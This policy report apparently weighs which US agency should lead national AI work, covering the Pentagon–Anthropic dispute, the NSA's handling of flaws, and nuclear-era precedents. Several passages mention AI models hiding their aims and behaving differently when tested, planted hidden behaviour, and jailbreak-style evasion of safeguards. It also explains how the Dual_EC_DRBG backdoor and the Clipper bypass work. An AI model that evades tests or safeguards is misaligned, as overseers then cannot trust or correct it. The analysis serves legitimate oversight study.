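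In the defence act for 2021, Congress tried to strengthen the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by having its director report to the deputy secretary and letting the director sign contracts worth up to $75 million a year. Late in 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks decided to merge the centre with the department's data office and a team of software specialists. By June 2022 it had become part of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the research and engineering office.

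The office changed bosses twice in seven years and went through a merger in between. On a generous reading, this happened because AI had become too important for a small experimental centre, but each upheaval probably delayed its leaders' work. Halperin's idea of organizational essence may explain why the office never became well established: officers make their careers in the services, and none of the services regards AI as its core mission. Meanwhile, the services built their own tools. In the spring of 2025 the Army blocked the Air Force's chatbot from Army networks because of worries about data security. In December the department launched GenAI.mil, a shared platform meant for everyone.

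An AGI project that started as an ordinary Pentagon office could easily have the same history. To avoid that, Congress would probably have to give the project its own budget and a director whom the next deputy secretary could not easily reassign.

### Safety as reliability

When military officers talk about safety, they usually mean that a system does what its commander intends and does not kill the wrong people. The main rule for AI weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

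Defense Department policy does not require a person to approve each shot an autonomous weapon fires. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and kind of target before launch. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must check that it complies with the laws of war. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, and some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, are exempt from it.

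The department is reviewing the directive in 2026, as Trump's June national security memorandum required. Even if the review leaves it intact, the directive will cover only weapons, not models that write software, plan supply routes or help design their own successors.

People who worry about AGI fear two other failures. A model might pursue aims its developers never intended and hide them during tests. Weapons tests can measure how often a missile hits the right target, but they are poor at detecting a system that recognises when it is being tested. A model might also work as intended but be misused by its owner, for instance to watch political opponents. Directive 3000.09 has no remedy for such misuse, because it is based on the assumption that the people giving orders have legitimate purposes.

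Military organisations can still be very careful. The Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the programme, personally interviewed its officers and insisted on strict training, and his successors serve eight-year terms. But developers understand frontier models far less well than engineers understood reactor physics. A reactor failure would also have killed the Navy's own sailors, whereas outsiders might suffer most of the harm from an AI failure.

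### The dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Defense Department cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the department used a special version called Claude Gov.

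The usage policy for that version let officials use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the model was used or stop the department from breaking the rules.

In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. Agencies can already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and a model could turn millions of such records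 into detailed accounts of people's lives.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that no vendor would ever have a veto over the department. He threatened that if Anthropic did not give way within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

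Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business of any kind with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Different parts of the department took different roles:

| Part of the department | What it did |
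|---|---|
| CDAO | Signed the July 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| Research and engineering | Negotiated over the limits, then wrote the memo justifying the designation |
| Acquisition, with the chief information officer | Recommended the designation |
| Chief information officer | Ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| Air Force | Told contractors to remove the products, then withdrew the instruction |
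| NSA | Continued to use Anthropic's Mythos model |

The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation relied on an analysis from the chief information officer. Michael was negotiating while building the case for punishment. In a memo of 2 March, he warned against relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

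### Exceptions to the ban

The department found it hard to do without Anthropic. In late March the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The article also describes how the NSA kept its access to Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that losing the model would make it far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected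 foreign networks, and a recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

In May Michael explained the exception by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling. Treating an unusually powerful hacking tool separately may be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models, because sabotage could do more damage in a tool the NSA relied on for its hardest targets than in an office chatbot.

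The Commerce Department was friendlier to Anthropic. On 2 September Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). An Energy Department official told the same outlet that "everybody wants" Claude. Lutnick's job is to promote American companies, and the Energy Department did not object to Anthropic's terms, so neither had much reason to share Hegseth's anger.

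### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She had already blocked the measures temporarily in March. The law behind the first designation covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence of that risk. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new model before use. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

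The second designation rested on a 2018 procurement law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. This law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find hostile intentions on Anthropic's part. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

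The judges also interpreted the same evidence differently. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin had noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

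For now the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies may buy from the company. Contractors have to remove its products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

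### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk). Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over Amodei.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also makes a practical argument, that letting the supplier of a critical system control its lawful uses creates uncertainty. Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That arrangement would be unworkable for missile defence. Lin, however, saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

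Anthropic's defenders answer that a seller may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department had alternatives, and one official said the department had recently installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and the quarrel was mostly about who had the right to decide.

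The disputes over Anthropic's two limits should be settled in different ways. Whether Claude can choose targets reliably is a technical question. Directive 3000.09 would also require the department to answer it before using a weapon that relied on Claude for targeting, and a shared test could have settled much of it. Whether the government should use AI to watch Americans on a large scale is a political question, which neither a company nor a defense secretary should settle. Congress could settle it with a law that would bind the department whichever model it used.

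Michael was still defending the designation on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said on CNBC that the company's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing Anthropic's standard commercial terms.

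### A customer that also writes the rules

The department controls part of what the "any lawful use" clause means, because the main American restriction on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that a defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. A company that accepts the clause therefore accepts whatever the directive permits after the 2026 review and any later ones.

The appeals court's ruling also gives the department strong power over its suppliers. Anthropic complained in its October petition that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The complaint comes from the losing side, but it is plausible for AI developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and the department could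 call any of those refusals a risk to its operations.

Developers could respond by keeping doubts to themselves. A company that found its model unreliable at some military task would have to consider what happened to Anthropic before reporting it. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could chill professional debate about AI risks. Nobody has measured the effect, and the companies that accepted the clause may still raise concerns in private.

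Anthropic was able to refuse because it had plenty of other customers, including friendlier parts of the government. If the Defense Department led the national effort and also controlled priority access to chips, a developer that refused would have far more to lose, and its allies in the Commerce Department would have less power to help.

This evidence comes from one feud between a combative defense secretary and an unusually outspoken company. The department had accepted the same two limits since 2024, so another secretary might accept similar ones again. Congress could reduce the risk by having a different agency decide whether a military AI system is safe enough to use.

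A government laboratory under the department would remove the private veto that Hegseth objected to. The people best placed to say that a model was not ready would then be government employees, and their jobs and clearances would depend on the officials who wanted to use it.

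## Intelligence agencies as lead

NSA officials kept using Anthropic's Mythos after the defense secretary ordered the company's products out of the rest of the department. They argued that it helped them find software flaws. Skill at finding such flaws is the main reason to let an intelligence agency lead a national AI effort. But NSA staff look for flaws partly to exploit them, which gives them a motive to keep their findings secret.

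### What each agency would bring

The NSA has the strongest claim among the intelligence agencies. Its mathematicians make and break codes, and its hackers get into well-defended foreign networks. It may also learn of thefts by intercepting communications. In September 2026 it joined the FBI and CISA in warning that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers (NSA 2026). Developers can spot some of this themselves from suspicious patterns of use.

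The NSA already has guarded buildings and classified networks that could hold an unreleased model, but they are not theft-proof. Edward Snowden copied secret NSA documents in 2013, and the Shadow Brokers later obtained the agency's hacking tools.

No public evidence suggests that the NSA has ever trained a frontier model, and it has lost people who might have helped it do so. According to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*, thousands of career staff left under pressure from the administration to shrink the workforce.

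The CIA is better at buying technology than at making it. It set up an investment firm, In-Q-Tel, in 1999 to fund start-ups, and in 2013 it hired Amazon to build a cloud service for the intelligence agencies. That experience would suit a directed programme. But the law that created the CIA denies it police powers and any role in internal security, so it would be an awkward supervisor of American companies.

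ODNI has no laboratory. Its research arm, IARPA, funds outside teams, and in 2019 it started a programme called TrojAI to detect hidden behaviour planted in AI models. In August 2025 the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. The testing centre that White House officials proposed for ODNI in 2026 would have needed many new people.

All three agencies also tend to be secretive. The NSA classifies even the size of its workforce, although the state of Maryland has published a figure of 39,000, according to Defense One (2025). This secrecy helps protect model weights, but it can also keep developers from learning about faults they need to fix.

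### The AI Security Center and NSPM-11

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. AP reported in *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) that he put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry to protect defence contractors. A year later, his successor, Timothy Haugh, said its purpose was to protect developers' intellectual property and defend models so that people use them properly, according to an official account carried by the 315th Airlift Wing.

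In the autumn of 2026 the NSA renamed its AI security centre the Super Intelligence Security Center. Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but his order kept the old legal definition for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the centre's work as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That could include a model that escapes its operators' control, but the rest of the page is about attacks, theft and damage by outsiders.

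The centre's staff help the agency adopt models as well as test them. Horizon reports that they are advising a study of how to run commercial AI on the most highly classified systems. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers because it wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* describes those talks as both model testing and a way to acquire the technology faster.

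Trump gave the centre more work in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he issued three days after the June executive order. The White House text divides the tasks as follows:

| Agency or official | Tasks in NSPM-11 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA Director | Form partnerships with AI companies, through the AI Security Center, to protect their models; help write standard methods for testing national security AI | 120 days |
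| Director of National Intelligence | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI; share the work on testing methods and on a joint security strategy | None for the intelligence work, 120 days for the rest |
| Defense secretary | Update the directive on autonomous weapons; speed up purchases of new models | 90 and 120 days |
| Energy secretary | Apply the Genesis Mission to national security; help plan secure computing | None for the first, 90 days for the second |
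| Secretary of State | Plan how to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies | None |
| CIA | Nothing by name, but it shares duties given to all intelligence agencies | Varies |
| Commerce secretary | Nothing | None |

The partnerships with companies may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. The NSA and ODNI must send their testing methods to two White House officials for review before publishing them "where appropriate", so some methods may remain unpublished.

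NSPM-11 also replaced an October 2024 memorandum in which Joe Biden had divided testing differently. He made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models. The NSA's centre was to run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear risks.

### Two reorganisations

In September 2026, General Joshua Rudd announced five mission centres for the NSA, each to be led by a director with roughly the powers of a deputy director of the agency. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a translation of a Washington Post report, relies on current and former officials who spoke anonymously. They said that Rudd had admitted he did not know how the change would work, and that he planned to make quick decisions he could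 reverse. He wants the centres fully running by mid-January 2027.

Rudd has also revived Tailored Access Operations, an elite hacking unit whose name the agency dropped in 2016. It will belong to the global intelligence centre and get a significantly larger budget. Cyber Command, which Rudd also leads, is buying more AI. Its request for one programme of AI for cyber operations rose from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

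In 2016 an earlier director tried to merge the NSA's offensive and defensive teams. Matishak found that many current and former officials consider that effort a failure. In 2019 the agency created a separate cybersecurity directorate. Another reorganisation, EVO25, began in 2025 and came to nothing. The NSA would therefore be taking on a national AI mission while its own reporting lines were still unsettled.

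The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made smaller changes. ExecutiveBiz reports that he turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity and data, and moved offensive hacking elsewhere. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. Ratcliffe said that the agency could not wait for "a risk-free approach" to new technology, and Rudd told senators that his first priority was speed. Press accounts describe both reorganisations as ways to use AI sooner, and neither includes a unit for studying whether the models stay under control.

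### Whether to use a flaw or report it

When NSA hackers find a flaw that a software company does not know about, they can report it or keep it secret. If they report it, the company can fix it, which makes both Americans and foreign targets who use the software safer. If they keep it secret, they can use it to spy until somebody else finds it.

The government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017:

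1. An agency that finds a new flaw, not yet publicly known, sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one working day. They include the CIA, ODNI and the Treasury, as well as the Commerce, Energy, State, Justice and Homeland Security departments.
3. Any member with a stake has five working days to agree or object. Members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence.
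4. If members still disagree after talks, an Equities Review Board votes.
5. A member that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

Agreements with foreign partners or private companies can prevent disclosure. The charter's definition of a vulnerability also excludes the misuse of a product's existing features.

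Outsiders know little about the results. The government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision, but it did not say how many it had kept. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically released more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own internal review, but that percentage does not measure how important the flaws were. The agency had reportedly used the flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after losing the tool that exploited the flaw, and many users had not installed the fix when the attack came.

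Keeping a flaw is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a private collection of about 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7 percent of them in a year. Researchers at Harvard, using different data, estimated 15 to 20 percent. The chance that someone else finds a flaw within n years, at a yearly rate r, is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw is about 25 percent at RAND's rate and 56 percent at 15 percent a year. AI models that search software for flaws should push the rate up. At an illustrative 30 percent a year, the five-year chance would be 83 percent. Secret flaws would then lose value quickly, which strengthens the case for reporting them.

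### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephones use an encryption chip designed by the NSA. The cipher was secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government would hold in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Police with legal authority to tap a call could get both halves and listen.

Six years earlier Congress had given NIST responsibility for civilian security standards, with the NSA as its adviser. NIST issued the Clipper standard in February 1994, although almost all the public comments opposed it. That summer Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the NSA's strong encryption while evading the police access. The chip sent a block of data that police needed for the wiretap, and the receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one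 passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average, or 42 minutes on the card he tested.

Few people outside the government bought the phones, and the plan was abandoned within a few years. Blaze could find the fault, even though the cipher stayed secret, because he had a working device to experiment on.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

NIST was again the publisher in 2006, when it approved four methods of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. The standard fixed two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the generator kept a secret number s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number afterwards is practically impossible. In each round the generator calculated

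new s = x(sP)

output = x((new s)Q), without its first 16 bits

where x means the point's horizontal coordinate. Suppose that whoever picked the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. That person could see one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point (new s)Q. Multiplying it by d gives (new s)P, and the coordinate of that point is the next secret number. After a little more output to check the guess, the rest would be predictable, and so would encryption keys made from it.

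In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had this number, but press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, described an NSA effort to weaken the standard. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had taken $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST advised people to stop using the generator in September 2013 and removed it from the final standard in 2015.

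Juniper Networks used the same generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. Intruders replaced that value in 2012, and the company discovered the change three years later. The episode shows that someone else can take over a back door.

The NSA's advice had sometimes made standards stronger. Outsiders long suspected a trapdoor in the federal encryption standard of 1977, on which the agency had advised IBM. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful attack that the cipher resisted unusually well, and the cipher's designers turned out to have already known about the attack. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by brute force. For more than a decade, outsiders could not tell which of the agency's advice had strengthened the cipher and which had weakened it.

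Distrust of the NSA outlasted the bad standard. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two ciphers the agency had designed, after delegates from several countries, including some American allies, said they did not trust it. In 2014 an advisory committee reviewing NIST's mistake had concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but needed enough experts of its own to be able to reject it.

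### If the product were a frontier model

No public record shows the NSA mishandling a model test, so this scenario is inference. Suppose a developer gives the agency an unreleased model with weak safeguards, and testers find that it breaks into networks better than any tool they have.

A software flaw stops being useful to the NSA once the manufacturer fixes it, but the agency can keep an AI model without safeguards even after the developer adds them to the public version. It would therefore lose less by reporting a dangerous model than by reporting an ordinary flaw. But it would also have a reason to prefer a delayed release, because foreign targets could not use the model to repair their own networks while few others had it. The agency's warning that the model was too dangerous to release might be correct and still serve its own interests.

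The model would also find flaws in other companies' software. Mythos found 10,000 or more, about 256 times as many as the government disclosed in all of 2023. A process built around individual recommendations and a voting board could not handle that number. Reporting every flaw at once also causes problems. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* describes outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches for flaws found by AI.

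The process might not cover weaknesses in the model itself. Using a cleverly worded request to get past a model's safeguards is arguably misuse of an available feature, which the charter excludes. The agency could then keep the method secret for use on foreign models. Its staff would have less reason to hide a finding that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, but also less reason to look for one.

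In December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and it urged operators of classified systems to upgrade. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The same discoveries could therefore help the NSA's own codebreakers.

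The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat but did not say which systems they affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Cloudflare's chief executive said the government had briefed his company on something important and that he could not yet give all the details (quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). In the same week, Anthropic published mathematical results that its unreleased models had found about newer encryption methods. It had first shown drafts to outside cryptographers, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Because the companies made the discoveries, the NSA could not have kept them to itself.

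### Why involve the NSA anyway

Supporters of an NSA role answer that defenders need to understand attacks, and that few people in government understand them better than the NSA's staff. Representative Jim Himes, who called it "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access, described the NSA as the home of "our real computational brains" (Defense One). Someone will eventually use such models to attack American networks, and the NSA would have to deal with the attacks. A memorandum that Trump signed a week after NSPM-11 confirms the agency's director as national manager for classified systems. He can issue emergency directives when those systems are at risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. Because of that duty, the NSA is also harmed if it leaves a serious flaw open. In January 2020 it reported a major Windows flaw to Microsoft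 and publicly took credit.

These are good arguments for access, which is all that Himes asked for. He also warned that a long feud with Anthropic would be a "massive liability" for national security.

If the NSA ran the secret hacking tests and CAISI published the results, roughly as in Biden's memorandum, the arrangement would have the weakness that Dual_EC_DRBG exposed. If CAISI received only summaries from the NSA, it would be publishing judgements under its own name that it could not check. CAISI would need cleared testers who could rerun some of the work, and the right to refuse to publish. A rule requiring the NSA to tell a developer about any fault in its model by a fixed date, unless officials from other agencies agreed to wait, would also help.

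### What the overseers can see

The House and Senate Intelligence committees can demand the classified results, and the law requires the agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". They also receive unpublished figures on withheld flaws. But they have small staffs, cannot rerun tests and can reveal little of what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not lawfully explain why, and the public found out only when Snowden leaked NSA documents three months later.

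The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States, usually after hearing only the government's side. The chief justice chooses its judges from the federal courts. Since 2008 the court has also reviewed the rules for collecting foreigners' communications through American companies. From 2006 it secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015 an appeals court that heard both sides ruled that the law had never authorised this collection.

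The surveillance court has no authority over model tests. It does not review which models the NSA counts as "covered", whether the agency has told a developer about a fault, or how it uses a model against foreigners abroad. The court also would not normally review the NSA's use of a model to analyse data about Americans that it had bought from brokers. In NSPM-11 Trump forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little where the law sets no rules. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's civil-liberties language as lip service.

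Congress assigned an independent privacy board to review counterterrorism programmes, but Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could sue, but the government could claim that the evidence was a state secret, and a judge who accepted the claim might dismiss the case.

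## The Energy Department and its national laboratories

The fight for control of atomic energy in 1945 and 1946 is one of the best documented American disputes over a strategic technology. Congress settled it by creating a civilian commission, whose laboratories and weapons plants passed to the Energy Department through two reorganisations. The department now designs nuclear warheads, funds particle accelerators and runs the government's main programme for using AI in science.

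### From the Army to a civilian commission

Civilians ran the first American work on an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, passed the work to the Army in 1942 because the project needed enormous factories and the Army's engineers knew how to build them. General Leslie Groves took charge that September and within days secured the highest priority rating for scarce materials.

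The War Department also drafted a law for peacetime, the May-Johnson bill, according to the Nuclear Museum. It proposed a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. People who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* records that Groves and Bush testified for it, and that Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, with some misgivings.

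Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge expected the Army to keep control of nuclear research, and they wanted to discuss their work freely again after the war. They formed local groups and lobbied in Washington against Army control, with help from Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor. Their national organisation became the Federation of American Scientists, which is now active in the debate over AI testing.

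The scientists also benefited from a change of committee. Andrew May, the bill's House sponsor, chaired the House Military Affairs Committee and allowed one day of hearings, then a second after protests. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement. Groves opposed it because he thought its security rules were weak and it gave the military too small a role. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners serve full-time, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people (Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*).

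The bill became harsher in Congress after the public learned in February 1946 that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Legislators changed the title of one section from "dissemination" of information to "control" of information, and allowed the death penalty for the gravest disclosures. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over the Army's laboratories and factories the following January. This gave the scientists the civilian control they had wanted, though they mostly lost on secrecy.

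### How the military regained influence

Senator Arthur Vandenberg's amendment to the McMahon Act created a Military Liaison Committee. Its officers could follow the commission's weapons work and complain to the heads of the War and Navy Departments, who could take the matter to the president. The law also required a military officer to run the commission's weapons division.

The larger change was the transfer of the bombs from the commission to the military. The act let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, but Truman mostly refused. In 1948 he told his advisers that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the commission kept almost the entire stockpile under Truman, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military obtained nearly every weapon.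 Only the president could authorise their use, whoever held them.

Changes in bomb design strengthened the officers' case for military custody. Early bombs had a removable core that civilians could keep in a separate vault. Designers later sealed the core inside the weapon, and commanders wanted finished weapons ready at their bases.

A civilian agency could lose control of a government AI model in much the same way. Commanders would want the model on their own classified networks, and once they had a copy, the agency could not easily take it back or see what they did with it. This inference rests on a single precedent. The agency could also lose control faster, because a model's weights can be copied in hours, while the military needed more than a decade to gain custody of the bombs.

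### What civilian control changed

Secrecy barely loosened. The McMahon Act itself created Restricted Data, and it ended atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The commission began sending radioactive isotopes to foreign researchers in 1947, over the objections of one commissioner. Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, was still furious a year later. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* quotes his complaint that the commissioners were reluctant to do anything that might offend very conservative legislators or the armed forces. *Atomic Shield* is the commission's official history, and *The President and the Bomb* points out that commission officials could alter the text, but they had little reason to invent criticism of themselves.

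Civilian control did not restrain nuclear weapons production. The US stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The armed forces said what they needed, the president approved it, and the Atomic Energy Commission built the weapons.

Scientists inside the government had a formal way to object. In October 1949 the civilian commission's main advisory committee, under Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the commission, with a new chairman, took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the bomb.

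The Atomic Energy Commission had trouble with safety because, from 1954, it had to both promote private nuclear power and license the reactors. Around 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated reactor core. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, researchers from the commission's laboratories described doubts that headquarters had played down. The office that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and its director cared more about a new type of reactor than about checking the existing ones.

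Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and in January 1975 a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own research staff, took over licensing. The weapons plants went first to a development agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department. The regulator had no authority over the plants, so the department mostly supervised itself. At Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for the bombs, about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste sat in 177 underground tanks, some of which leaked. The department requested $8.18 billion for environmental cleanup and $7.14 billion for its Office of Science in its 2027 budget, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

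A second agency helped only where it had the power to inspect. If Congress set up an AI regulator but exempted classified systems, the riskiest government models could easily go without outside inspection, as the weapons plants did.

### Rival laboratories under contract

Groves first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. Several leading physicists refused, so he hired the University of California to employ them. Nearly all the department's laboratories still work this way. The government owns the land, buildings and machines, and a university or company runs the site for a fee. The arrangement helps the laboratories recruit and lets their scientists disagree with Washington a little more safely than civil servants can.

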